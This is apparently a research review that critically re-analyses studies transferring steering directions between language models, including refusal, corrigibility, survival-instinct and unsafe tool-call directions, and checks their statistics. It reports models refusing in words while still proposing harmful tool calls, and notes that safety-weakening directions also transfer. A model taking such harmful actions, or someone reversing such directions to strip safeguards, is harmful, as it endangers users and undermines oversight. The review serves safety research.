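The comparison with random matrices is uninformative unless their entries were on the same scale as the real ones, and Bello and colleagues don't state the scale. Random entries with a standard deviation of 1 would give an error of about 5,430, because the numbers are larger. Random rows of length 1 would give 113. But the argument depends on the length of the real rows. If their length were 2, chance would give about 226, and an error of 114 would be much better than chance.

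A chance-level fit would not be evidence against the hypothesis either, because the test treats row 500 of each dictionary as the same feature, but separately trained autoencoders number their features arbitrarily. Even two models with identical features would produce an error near 113 if their rows were in different orders. A better test would first match features that activate on the same texts, then fit the map on some of the matched pairs and use it to predict the rest.

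Bello and colleagues also fitted a map to 9B activations from the feature strengths that a sparse autoencoder computes in the 2B model. Its error on new text was 5.44, against 5.94 for the map from ordinary 2B activations. The autoencoder computes the feature strengths from the 2B activation, so they can't contain any information that the activation lacks, although Bello and colleagues had expected features to do better because recovering them from an activation may lose information. But the computation is nonlinear and produces far more feature strengths than there are numbers in the activation, so the lower error suggests that part of the relation between the two models is nonlinear.

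### Starting a text in one model and finishing it in another

Model stitching tests whether one model can use another's converted activations. Chen and colleagues run a text through the early layers of one model, use a map to convert its activations, and let the later layers of a second model finish the prediction. They fit the maps for both directions together, with a penalty when one does not undo the other. They measure the combined model's loss, which is lower when it gives the correct next token a higher probability.

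| Family | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small start, large finish | Large start, small finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2, small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe the stitched predictions as close to those of the original models. That is fair for GPT-2, where starting in the small model and finishing in the larger one works about as well as using the small model alone. In Gemma, the same combination is worse than either model alone. Its loss is 0.92 higher than the 9B model's, so the correct token typically gets about 40% of the probability that the 9B model assigns it. Bello and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both transfer steering directions within the Gemma family.

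The smaller width of the 2B model explains only part of the Gemma loss. When Chen and colleagues compress the 9B model's activations to 2,304 numbers, expand them again, and let the 9B model finish, the loss is 2.66, or 0.30 above normal. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in what the two models have computed by that point and from any relation that a linear map misses.

Mapping the small model's activations into the larger model's space and back loses less than 1% in every family. This is not strong evidence for shared features, because almost any map into a larger space can be undone, even a random one, and the training penalty favors maps that can be undone.

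### Which features carry over

Stitching loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it doesn't show which features survive the conversion. Chen and colleagues therefore converted whole sparse autoencoders from the small model to the larger one. Without further training, the converted autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B left 42% of the variation in activations unexplained, compared with 21% for the original in Gemma-2-2B. Converted autoencoders were more useful as starting points for training. In Pythia, training from a converted autoencoder took 30% to 50% less computation to reach a high standard than training from scratch, even including the computation used to fit the map. The converted features also turned less during training than features that started at random, which suggests that the map had put many of them near the right directions.

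They then sorted features in GPT-2 into structural and semantic ones by having another language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content. They called a feature structural if it stayed active in every version (for example, one for the last comma in a list) and semantic otherwise (for example, one for food). To measure transfer, they correlated each feature's estimated contribution to the next token in the small model with its contribution in the larger one after conversion.

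Structural features transferred fairly consistently, whereas semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings. The split between structural and semantic features is rough because it depends on how well a language model rewrote the sentences. But refusal and deception depend on meaning, so a team transferring a safety direction should expect the semantic pattern, where success with one concept is weak evidence that the next will transfer.

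A few features with a known function inside GPT-2 kept that function after conversion. Two of them appear to regulate how confident the model is in its prediction. Another makes an attention head (a component that brings in information from earlier tokens) inactive. After conversion, it still did this to one head in the larger model but had the opposite effect on another head. A converted direction can therefore keep its intended effect and gain an unintended one.

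The clearest example of uneven transfer is a steering experiment with languages. Chen and colleagues found directions that make Gemma-2-2B answer English prompts in each of 20 other European languages, and converted them for Gemma-2-9B. For seven of these languages, the table shows the share of 163 answers that were in the intended language.

| Language | 2B, native direction | 9B, native direction | 9B, transported from 2B |
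|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 55% | 0% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Six of the 20 transported directions produced the intended language in more than half of answers, and 12 produced it in at most 4%. Directions for languages that were more common in a sample of web text tended to transfer better.

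Transfer fails for Greek even though both models have a direction that produces Greek more than 80% of the time, so the cause can't be a missing feature in either model. The most likely cause is that the map was fitted on OpenWebText, a collection of mostly English web pages. Greek is rare in it, so the fitting data contained little evidence of how Greek in one model corresponds to Greek in the other. A safety team could have the same problem if the behaviour it wants to change is rare in the texts it uses to fit the map.

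For French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, the transported direction did far better than the native one. The native directions for these languages worked well in the 2B model but failed in the 9B model, so the gap more likely reflects a poor choice of direction or strength in the 9B model than a real advantage of transfer.

Directions for following formatting instructions were even weaker when converted between the chat versions of the two models. Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause is the special markers that divide a chat into turns. They computed these directions at the end of the prompt, just after such markers, but the text used to fit the map contained none. Many refusal directions are computed at the same position, so a map for a chat model should probably be fitted on text in chat format.

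### Variants of one base model

Models fine-tuned from the same base model start with the same weights, so their activations start in the same coordinates and a vector from one can be used in another without being mapped. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* with steering vectors for mathematical reasoning. They trained one vector per layer using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, then moved the full set into another variant of the same model. They measured transfer on a scale where 0 is the receiving model's score without steering and 1 is its score with vectors trained on it directly.

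Across 14 ordered pairs of Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 variants, the median result was about 0.34. The best was 0.94, from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B to its instruction-tuned version. The worst was −0.34, from the math version of Qwen2.5-7B to the instruction-tuned version, where the vectors did harm. So vectors may not transfer even between models that share a starting point.

Vectors transferred better from base models to instruction-tuned models (0.94, 0.55 and 0.74) than in the opposite direction (0.38, 0.36 and 0.28). The scoring scale may partly explain this, because a modest improvement from borrowed vectors looks large if an instruction-tuned model gains little from its own. Sinii and colleagues did not fit maps between the variants, so it is unclear how much of the loss a map could recover.

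Some of the success may also have a simpler cause than shared reasoning directions. In a separate single-layer experiment, Sinii and colleagues found that a vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B worked largely by making the answer begin with the word "To". Adding that word to the prompt gave about three quarters of the vector's improvement. An effect this simple could transfer between models that have little else in common.

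### Models from different families

The evidence most at odds with a universal set of directions comes from subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's outputs acquires one of that model's traits, such as a fondness for cats, even though the outputs are only lists of numbers. The trait transfers mainly when the two are copies of the same model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the trait acts like a steering vector in the first model, and that training gives the second model a similar vector.

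To see why this fails between different models, the researchers extracted directions for ten traits (four animals and six emotions) from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. They steered each model with its own direction and measured whether text with the same trait became more predictable to that model. The model's own text reliably did. But steering OLMo made Qwen's number lists less predictable to it and did not change how well it predicted Qwen's ordinary writing about the traits. Between two versions of OLMo-3, steering made the text more predictable in every case.

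Blank and colleagues conclude that a steering vector has a part that carries meaning and a part specific to the model. This is a reason to expect incomplete transfer. A map fitted on general text can at best transfer the part that the two models share, and the native direction may owe some of its effect to the model-specific part. Their experiment never moves a vector from one model to another, so it doesn't show that a map between Qwen and OLMo would fail.

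Studies that do fit maps between families get mixed results. Sadeghi and Becker converted truthfulness directions between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The transported direction had nearly the full effect of the native one in three of the six ordered pairs, and 40% to 50% of that effect in the other three. The strong pairs (Qwen to Llama, Gemma to Llama and Gemma to Qwen) were the three in which the source has more parameters than the target. Three models of similar size are too few to establish that size is the cause, since they also differ in training data and design. But the pattern suggests that directions may transfer less well from weaker models to stronger ones.

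*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) also reports large differences between pairs of Llama and Qwen models, here when transferring refusal directions with maps that connect many layers at once. Its results suggest that using more layers does not by itself make transfer reliable.

Agarwal (2026) also converted steering directions between independently trained language models. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, says Agarwal reports a win rate of 71.0% at the best positive strength for each pair. At one fixed strength, the same method's average effect was −0.004, practically zero. Pinto points out that choosing the best of several noisy results inflates the score, so the win rate alone is weak evidence that the converted directions have much effect.

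The most encouraging results across architectures concern emotions in models that process both images and text. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extracted directions for six emotions from Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Ministral-3-8B. Directions for the same emotion in Ministral and Qwen had a cosine similarity near zero, as expected for models with unrelated coordinates. The paper then fitted a map between models on generic photographs, without using the emotion directions or their labels. After conversion, the average similarity was 0.47. It was 0.70 when the map was fitted on neutral faces instead.

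The converted directions also changed how the receiving model interpreted faces. When Xing and colleagues combined the directions from all three models, the result steered Gemma-3 at 12 and 27 billion parameters, neither of which had contributed to it. These results show that two models can share a direction without a common developer or architecture. However, recognising an emotion in a face is very different from refusing a dangerous request, and directions for six basic emotions may be unusually easy to share.

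### Choosing a pair

The model family predicts transfer less well than the concept and the text used to fit the map. The direction for Greek failed to transfer within Gemma-2, while the one for truthfulness transferred almost completely from Gemma to Llama, which has a different developer and tokenizer. A shared tokenizer is convenient, but these results don't suggest that it is required. A shared base model matters more if the team wants to copy a vector without fitting a map.

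A team can check two of the more important conditions before it steers the large model. The direction should work in the source model, and the fitting texts should make the source activations vary along it. The Greek direction probably met only the first condition. If the variation is small, the team can add texts on related subjects, as Xing and colleagues in effect did when they replaced generic photographs with neutral faces. The team should still keep the contrast pairs out of the fit.

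The layers should also hold the same features, and relative depth seems a reasonable guide to this. Chen and colleagues found that layer 33 of Gemma-2-9B had the activations that correlated best with those of layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. These layers are 79% and 77% of the way through their respective models. Bello and colleagues used layers that matched less closely in depth, yet their converted directions still steered the 9B model. A good match therefore helps to justify a map but may not be essential for every behaviour.

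## Do transported directions change safety-related answers?

In the broadest test, Huang and colleagues took directions for eleven concepts from three chat models of similar size (Llama-2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) and converted each direction for the other two models. Seven concepts use multiple-choice pairs from Panickssery and colleagues: corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), survival instinct, hallucination, myopic reward (preferring short-term gains) and coordination with other AI systems. The other four are fairness, harmfulness, happiness and fear.

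Huang and colleagues measured the seven multiple-choice concepts in two ways, with 50 test questions for each. The first measure is the probability the model gives to the answer that shows the behaviour. The second is a score from 0 to 10 that GPT-4o mini gave to the model's written answers. Despite the concept's name, a written answer scores high on survival instinct when it accepts being shut down.

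The table shows the average probability of the corrigible answer. The last two columns both show results for transported directions and differ only in the text Huang and colleagues used to fit the map.

| Target | Source | Unsteered | Native direction | Map fitted on corrigibility | Map fitted on another concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Qwen2 | 63.80% | 91.20% | 91.36% | 73.58% |
| Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | 63.80% | 91.20% | 91.41% | 83.96% |
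| Qwen2 | Llama-2 | 54.31% | 74.09% | 75.10% | 74.20% |
| Qwen2 | Llama-3.1 | 54.31% | 74.09% | 75.15% | 67.19% |
| Llama-3.1 | Llama-2 | 81.58% | 90.05% | 90.63% | 90.98% |
| Llama-3.1 | Qwen2 | 81.58% | 90.05% | 90.34% | 89.23% |

The transported direction matches the native one to within about a point in every pair when the map is fitted on corrigibility. When the map is fitted on another concept, the transported direction's gain ranges from about a third of the native gain to slightly more than the native gain.

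### Why the close match proves little

The near-match follows from fitting the map on the corrigibility examples themselves, as two lines of algebra show. Let the columns of H_S and H_T be the source and target activations for these texts. Let w be the list of weights that turns them into a difference of means, with 1/m for each of the m texts that show the behaviour and −1/m for each of the m that do not. The two native directions are then v_S = H_S w and v_T = H_T w. If the map fits every text exactly, then

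A H_S = H_T

A v_S = A H_S w = H_T w = v_T

If someone replaced Llama-2's activations with random numbers, the map would still convert the Qwen2 direction into the difference between the two groups' averages.

Huang and colleagues' datasets were small enough to allow an exact fit for every concept and every pair of models. Their appendix lists 290 examples for corrigibility and between 128 and 1,000 for each of the other concepts. If each example is a pair, no concept has more than 2,000 texts, which is fewer than the 4,096 numbers in an activation from either Llama model or the 3,584 in one from Qwen2-7B. The small differences between the native column and the next one probably come from rounding in the computation of the map.

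For fairness, harmfulness, happiness and fear, Huang and colleagues use the first principal component of the differences between paired examples instead of their average, so the equality no longer holds exactly. The transported direction is still a combination of the target model's own differences, but the weights come from the source model.

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, similarly object that a flexible map can build the target's own refusal direction even if the two models do not share one. They therefore also test a map that can only rotate, and they convert random directions for comparison. A rotation preserves all distances and angles between texts, so it can fit well only if the texts are already arranged similarly in both models.

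### Maps fitted on another concept

The last column of the table is more informative. Sadeghi and Becker point out that when a map was fitted without a concept's texts, a transported direction can work only to the extent that both models encode the concept along directions that the map connects.

Huang and colleagues report that transported directions failed to move the target model towards the concept in 4 of 216 cases when the map was fitted on the concept's own examples, and in 17 of 216 when it was fitted on another concept. But each of their printed tables has only 108 comparisons. A recount from those tables gives 10 failures and two ties for the concept's own map, and 22 failures for another concept's map. The next table breaks down these counts and adds average gains calculated from the same results.

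| Measure | Native direction | Map fitted on the same concept | Map fitted on another concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: average gain in probability | 11.7 points | 11.6 points | 10.0 points |
| Multiple choice: wrong way | 2 of 21 | 4 of 42 | 4 of 42 |
| Written answers: average gain in score | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Written answers: wrong way | 5 of 21 | 6 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| Other four concepts: wrong way | 1 of 12 | 0 of 24 | 2 of 24 |

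A direction transported through a map fitted on another concept keeps about 85% of the average native gain on multiple choice, but just over half on written answers, which are closer to what users see. The shared question format may explain part of the gap. All seven concepts use the same kind of question, so the texts used to fit a map on sycophancy, for example, also include many that end in an answer letter.

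Twelve of the 16 failures on written answers are drops of less than 0.25 on a ten-point scale, which could easily be noise with 50 questions. The two largest drops, which are harder to dismiss as noise, came from steering Llama-3.1 towards refusal. Its refusal score fell from 4.92 to 2.82 with the direction from Llama-2 and to 3.30 with the one from Qwen2. On multiple choice, the same two directions raised the probability of the refusing option from 77% to 80% and 85% respectively, so a team that checked only those answers would have judged both transfers successful. In five of the six pairs of models, one measure of refusal rose while the other fell.

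The native refusal directions also lowered the written score slightly in all three models, so transfer isn't the only cause of the drop. This fits Ali and colleagues' finding that chat models are hard to steer further towards refusal. But no native direction lowered the score by more than 0.62, so the map probably added to the drop in Llama-3.1.

The results for the other four concepts look better partly because Huang and colleagues chose a strength by hand for each combination of concept, source and target. They chose strengths from 0.5 to 20 and do not mention using a separate set of questions to choose them. For the seven multiple-choice concepts, they kept the strength at 1, which makes those results a fairer test.

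### Are the maps themselves alike?

Huang and colleagues argue that borrowed maps work because maps fitted on different concepts are numerically similar. They measure the distance between two matrices as the norm of their difference. For maps from Llama-2 to Qwen2, this distance is 574 between maps for different concepts and 3,855 between a fitted map and a random matrix.

These figures in fact suggest that the maps have little in common. A random matrix with 4,096 × 3,584 entries of standard deviation 1 has a norm of about 3,831. A distance of 3,855 from such a matrix implies that a fitted map has a norm of about

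√(3,855² − 3,831²) ≈ 430

Two unrelated matrices of that size would be about 430 × √2 ≈ 608 apart, which is not much more than 574. The fitted maps seem alike only in comparison with a random matrix nine times their size. The calculation assumes a standard deviation of 1, but the reported distances for all three pairs of models are close to the values expected under that assumption. Maps from Llama-3.1 to Llama-2 give almost the same result, while those from Qwen2 to Llama-3.1 are too small for the method to measure.

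Dissimilar maps can still convert a particular direction in the same way. Each map depends only on how activations vary across its own few hundred or few thousand texts, so two maps may differ in other directions without affecting steering. The similarity of the matrices is therefore weak evidence, and the argument rests on the steering results.

A random matrix also serves as the control for steering. With it, the target usually gives each answer a probability near 50%, as if choosing a letter at random. If this matrix has the same scale, it makes a direction about 60 times longer, which is enough to overwhelm the activation. In that case, the control shows that a very large push disrupts the model, but not how much the fitted map's success depends on its accuracy. A random direction of the same length as the transported one would be a better comparison. Huang and colleagues also copied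 directions between the two Llama models without a map. Most of these results were near 50% too, so sharing a developer and an activation length was not enough for copied directions to work reliably.

### From half a billion to seven billion parameters

Huang and colleagues, Bello and colleagues, and *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* all report that directions that weaken safety also transfer. Huang and colleagues converted a harmfulness direction from Qwen2-0.5B for use in Qwen2-7B, where it had a larger effect than in the small model. This is their main evidence that a weak model can steer a stronger one.

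The exact-fit problem applies here too, because an activation in Qwen2-0.5B has 896 numbers and the map comes from only the concept's own 128 examples, or at most 256 texts. The transported direction was therefore a weighted combination of differences between the large model's own activations, and the small model supplied only the weights in that combination. This may be why the direction worked better in the large model than in the small model it nominally came from.

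In an appendix, Huang and colleagues repeat the experiment with the seven multiple-choice concepts and report that the effect grows with strength. Corrigibility, refusal and AI coordination have 290 to 408 examples each, few enough for the map to fit them exactly. The other four have 903 to 1,000, which is generally too many for an exact fit, so their results are more informative. However, a map with 896 inputs would explain almost half of the variation in 2,000 texts even if the two models had nothing in common. Testing small-to-large transfer with a map fitted to another concept would have settled whether the effect depends on something the models have in common, but Huang and colleagues report no such result.

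### Gemma-2, from 2 billion to 9 billion parameters

Bello and colleagues avoid the exact-fit problem by fitting their maps on general text, with far more tokens than a source activation has dimensions. They first tried three simple behaviours in the base models: writing in capitals, mentioning dogs and writing in French. Directions from the 2-billion-parameter model steered the 9-billion-parameter one, and they worked better when the map started from sparse autoencoder features instead of ordinary activations.

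The experiments on behaviours closer to safety used 13 sets of multiple-choice questions from the collection that Tan and colleagues had used to test steering. Each question was scored by the logit difference, which is the gap between the raw scores of the two answers. Braun and colleagues used the same measure.

Bello and colleagues steered the 9B model with its native direction and then with the transported one, and at each steering strength they correlated the two sets of logit differences across questions. Averaged over strengths, the correlation was 0.81 for corrigibility, 0.73 for myopic reward (the lowest of the 13) and 0.98 for believing that no humans are watching (the highest). They conclude that the transported directions are about as effective as the native ones.

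A high correlation doesn't support that conclusion. Suppose the logit differences for four questions are −2, 0, 1 and 3 without steering. The native direction raises each by 1, to −1, 1, 2 and 4, and the transported direction does nothing. The correlation between the two steered sets is exactly 1, because the same questions score high in both. At a steering strength of zero, any two directions give a perfect correlation.

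Bello and colleagues also report the mean squared error, which would detect this failure. It is 1 in the example and between 0.005 and 0.096 in their results, so their typical gap between native and transported steering is 0.07 to 0.31 logits. That is a good match if native steering changes the logit difference by several units, but a poor one if the change is only 0.3. They don't report the size of this change. A more direct test would have been to correlate the changes that native and transported steering each produce relative to the unsteered model.

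The low correlation for myopic reward is informative because questions that score high under both native and transported steering tend to push correlations up. The correlation has a standard deviation of 0.34 across strengths, so it must have fallen below 0.4 at one or more strengths, where native and transported steering clearly diverged.

In the refusal experiment, Bello and colleagues steered the chat versions of both models at a range of strengths and had GPT-4.1 judge whether the models' answers to harmful requests were harmless. They report that transported directions had the same effect as native ones, whether the direction came from the 2B or the 9B model. They tested one map fitted partly on chat logs and another fitted only on general text.

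Each point on their curves is an average over 15 samples. If half of the answers are harmless, the standard error of such an average is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 15) ≈ 0.13

and the standard error of the difference between two of them is about 0.18. At a single strength, native and transported steering would have to differ by about 36 percentage points before the gap stood out from chance. Fifteen samples are enough to show that a direction has a large effect, such as a fall from 14 harmless answers to 3. They can't show that two directions have equal effects. Nor can they show that a model is safe, since one that answers harmfully 18% of the time will still give 15 harmless answers in a row about once in 20 attempts.

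Comparing whole curves gives more precision. With ten strengths and independent samples, the average gap between two curves would have a margin of error of about 11 points. That would be precise enough to support a claim that the two directions have broadly similar effects, but the comparison could still miss a difference that matters in deployment.

Bello and colleagues asked the judge, GPT-4.1, whether each answer was harmless because it always said no when they asked whether the model had refused. This also limits the results, since a garbled or evasive answer can be harmless without being a refusal. They used only harmful requests, so the experiment cannot show whether a direction makes the model refuse harmless ones.

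### Refusal without refusal examples from the target

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, steer towards refusal without fitting a map between two models. They run 300 ordinary benchmark prompts, called anchors, through every model. In each source model, they compute a refusal direction and its cosine similarity with each anchor's activation, measured from the average anchor activation. They then average these 300 similarities over the source models. In the target, they multiply each anchor's activation by that anchor's averaged similarity and add up the results.

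This construction does not use the target's own refusal examples, so an exact fit cannot produce the result. The target was Mistral-7B, and the sources were Llama, Qwen, Phi and Gemma models. On prompts from the dataset that supplied the refusal examples, the refusal rate was 22 percentage points higher at strength 5 than at strength −5. On two other sets of prompts, the differences were 43 and 46 points. Random directions had almost no effect. On some sets, the transported direction produced more refusals than the native one.

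These differences compare steering towards refusal with steering away from it, so they overstate what a team would gain over the unsteered model. Kim and Han also scored refusals with Llama Guard 3, a classifier for unsafe content, which may count a harmless but unhelpful answer as a refusal. They also used the target's labels when choosing layers. For each model, they pick the depth where its behaviour directions best match those of the other models, which requires computing native directions in the target. The match changes little across the middle layers, so using the labels probably had a small effect on the result.

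After conversion to anchor coordinates, directions for the same behaviour had an average similarity of 0.79 among the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families, but only 0.19 between Gemma-2 and those four. Bello and colleagues' success within the Gemma-2 family is therefore weak evidence that Gemma-2 would respond to a direction from another developer's model.

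## Does a transported direction make a larger model safer when it uses tools?

The refusal results above come from multiple-choice and written answers, but many deployed models also call tools. The developer describes a set of functions to the model, the model outputs a function's name and arguments in a fixed format, and a program carries out the call. A model can therefore cause harm through a tool call even when its written reply is harmless. It can even refuse a request in writing and still make the harmful call in the same conversation, because the program runs the call regardless of the surrounding text.

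### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured how often models refuse a request in text but still attempt a forbidden tool call. They gave six frontier models harmful requests in fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals, along with tools that return private data. Even when the system prompt told the models to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool, they found 219 such cases, spread across all six models. When the system prompt encouraged tool use instead, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 cases where it refused in text.

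Their results also show that a model can look safe because it rarely calls tools. Without any safety instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of cases, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. But Claude often called no tool at all. Among cases with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. A steering direction may likewise reduce unsafe calls just by making the model less willing to act, so a test of steering has to include legitimate tasks.

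Open models show the same gap between what they refuse in chat and what they do with tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on matched requests with and without tools. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe call when tools were available. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) found that refusal of harmful requests fell from 94% in chat to 10% with tools in Llama-3.1-8B, from 89% to 61% in Llama-3.1-70B, and from 73% to 45% in Ministral-3-8B. Most of the fall came from showing the model the tools and telling it to use them, since a system prompt that encouraged tool use made little difference when no tools were available. The models' activations still distinguished harmful from benign requests, so the information that a steering direction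 could use was still there.

A refusal direction taken from chat works poorly when applied during tool use. In Llama-3.1-70B, Gupta and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only 0.21 between the direction that separates harmful from benign requests in chat and the one that separates them when tools are present, compared with 0.74 to 0.80 in three of the other models. In Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B, steering with the chat direction strongly enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of benign calls. Weaker steering in Mistral-7B reduced unsafe calls from 27% to 17% of harmful requests without changing benign tool use. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) also reports that the effect of a chat refusal direction on tool calls depends on the model. A direction meant for tool use should probably come from tool-use data.

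### How the experiment works

In their October 2026 study PRISM, Bonás and colleagues built such directions and transported them within three model families: Qwen3.5 from 9 to 27 billion parameters, Ministral-3 from 8 to 14 billion, and Llama-3.1 from 8 to 70 billion. The requests come from *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark written for this purpose. In each of its 108 scenarios, a user makes an ordinary-sounding workplace request that is clearly wrong, such as filtering out job applicants who went to public schools. Every scenario comes with the same 21 tools, none of them harmful in itself. For example, the tool for processing candidates can filter by qualifications or by schooling, so a model can't base a refusal on the tool's name.

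Each request comes with one of two system prompts. The "ethical" prompt tells the model to refuse unethical, illegal or harmful requests, and the "neutral" prompt omits that instruction. Across the 30 models in the original benchmark, the rate of harmful actions was 2.76% with the ethical prompt and 13.64% with the neutral one. PRISM measures how much steering reduces unsafe calls in the larger models under the neutral prompt, where there are more unsafe calls to reduce.

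A response counts as unsafe if it proposes a valid tool call that advances the harmful request and would change something or have consequences outside the conversation. Calls that only look up information don't count. A response that proposes an unsafe call still counts as unsafe if its text refuses the request. No program carries out the proposed calls in this part of the study.

To find a direction, the researchers sampled four responses to each request from the small model and computed z, the fraction that were unsafe. They then weighted the activation h at the end of each request by how far its z was above or below the average z̄:

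v = mean((z − z̄) · h)

They did this separately in five languages (Portuguese, English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi) and added the results. If every z is 0 or 1, and a share p of the requests has z = 1, the formula for one language reduces to

v = p(1 − p) · (mean(h | unsafe) − mean(h | not unsafe))

which is an ordinary difference of means apart from its length. The weighting lets a request that produced two unsafe responses out of four count for something in between. The direction points towards unsafe calls, so making the model safer means steering with a negative strength.

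This direction comes only from harmful requests. It contrasts the ones the small model acts on with the ones it doesn't, whereas the direction from Gupta and colleagues contrasts harmful requests with benign ones.

The researchers used 35 scenarios to find the direction, 16 to choose the layer, 17 to choose the strength and 40 for the final test. They kept closely related requests, and all translations of a request, in the same group, so that no test scenario was a near-copy of one used earlier. They built the transfer map from benign tool-use text only. Each test condition has 800 responses (40 scenarios in five languages, with four samples each). Because the 40 scenarios fall into 19 groups of related requests, these responses amount to far fewer than 800 independent observations, so the researchers computed their margins of error by resampling whole groups.

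### The reductions

| Target | Strength | Unsafe, no steering | Unsafe, steered | Change in points (adjusted interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | −1 | 18.57% | 10.88% | −7.65 (−13.79 to −1.02) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −4 | 48.36% | 13.02% | −35.15 (−49.84 to −19.87) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | none | 1.00% | not tested | none |

The changes differ slightly from a plain subtraction because they include only pairs in which the judge gave a valid verdict on both responses. The intervals allow for the number of comparisons. Both exclude zero, although for Ministral the true reduction could be as small as one point.

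In both models, the ethical prompt without steering led to unsafe rates well below those achieved by the transported directions under the neutral prompt: 4.38% in Llama-3.1-70B and 0.75% in Ministral-3-14B. Steering would be most useful as an addition to the written instruction, but Bonás and colleagues tested that combination only in Llama-3.1-8B, with directions found in that model. Its unsafe rate was 53.92% with the ethical prompt alone and 16.88% when they added the model's own direction with negative strength. This suggests that steering may help most in models that follow safety instructions badly.

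Qwen3.5-27B has no result, rather than a failed transfer, because the selection rule left it unsteered after it made no eligible calls in the 340 development responses. It made unsafe calls in 8 of the 800 test responses, so even a perfect intervention could have lowered that rate by only one percentage point.

The Qwen pair also tests one argument for starting with a small model, which is that it can supply unsafe examples the larger model lacks. Under the neutral prompt, the small model had the higher unsafe rate in every family: 2.4% against 1.0% for Qwen, 20.6% against 18.6% for Ministral, and 69.5% against 48.4% for Llama. But both Qwen models rarely misbehave, and in the other two families the larger model misbehaves often enough to supply its own examples. When applied with the opposite sign, the transported directions raised the rate of unsafe calls in all three target models. In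 Qwen3.5-27B, the increase was far larger than with the native direction. That native direction was probably computed from very few unsafe responses, so this is some evidence that a small model can help when examples are scarce, though the two directions were applied at different strengths.

Bonás and colleagues also got unsafe examples from a copy of the same model with its weights compressed to four bits each. Compression raised the share of unsafe responses from 4% to 8% in Qwen3.5-9B and from 14% to 27% in Ministral-3-8B, but lowered it from 66% to 53% in Llama-3.1-8B. They combined the compressed copy's labels with the original model's activations, and the resulting directions changed unsafe rates by about as much as the usual directions did, with differences of at most 1.8 points. A team whose large model produces few unsafe responses could try compressing that model instead of using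 a smaller one, though the study tested compression only on the three small models.

### Comparison with native directions and controls

The researchers also computed several control directions and the larger models' native directions, and applied each at the same layer and strength as the transported one. The table shows the results for negative strengths, in percentage points. Benign accuracy is the share of 914 legitimate tool tasks that the model completes correctly.

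| Direction | Ministral-3-14B, unsafe calls | Ministral-3-14B, benign accuracy | Llama-3.1-70B, unsafe calls | Llama-3.1-70B, benign accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transported | −7.65 | −0.77 | −35.15 | 0.00 |
| Native | −10.54 | −3.39 | −29.92 | +0.44 |
| Any tool call | −10.29 | −3.17 | −28.41 | +0.44 |
| Probe | −3.14 | −0.55 | −14.77 | −0.22 |
| Shuffled labels | +6.78 | +0.11 | −17.55 | +0.33 |
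| Random (three) | −0.50 to +1.63 | −0.55 to −0.11 | −1.01 to +0.76 | −0.11 to +0.11 |

In Llama, the transported direction removed about five points more than the native one. The adjusted interval for the difference, 0.08 to 12.40 points, barely excludes zero. In Ministral, the native direction had the larger effect at equal strength but reduced benign accuracy more.

The Ministral comparison reverses when each direction runs at the strength the selection rule chose for it. The transported direction lowered unsafe calls by 7.65 points at a strength of −1, while the native direction lowered them by 2.76 points at only −0.25. This advantage comes from the fourfold difference in strength, and the researchers chose the strengths using just 17 scenarios. The figures therefore don't establish that transfer beats direct estimation in both models, but both comparisons support the more modest conclusion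 that the transported directions are competitive with native ones.

Random directions changed the unsafe rate by at most 1.63 points in any of the larger models, so pushing the activations the same distance in an arbitrary direction does not explain the reductions. But in Llama-3.1-8B with the ethical prompt, three random directions each lowered the unsafe rate by 10 to 15 points, which suggests that almost any disturbance can interfere with unsafe calls in some settings.

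### What the labels contribute

The direction from shuffled labels is a harder test. The researchers gave each group of scenarios the unsafe fractions of another group and computed the direction as before. This breaks the link between an activation and the behaviour that followed it, so the resulting direction should not steer the model if steering depends on correct labels. But with the unsafe sign, it moved Llama-3.1-70B more than the transported direction did, and with the safe sign, it lowered unsafe calls by 17.55 points, about half of the transported direction's 35.15.

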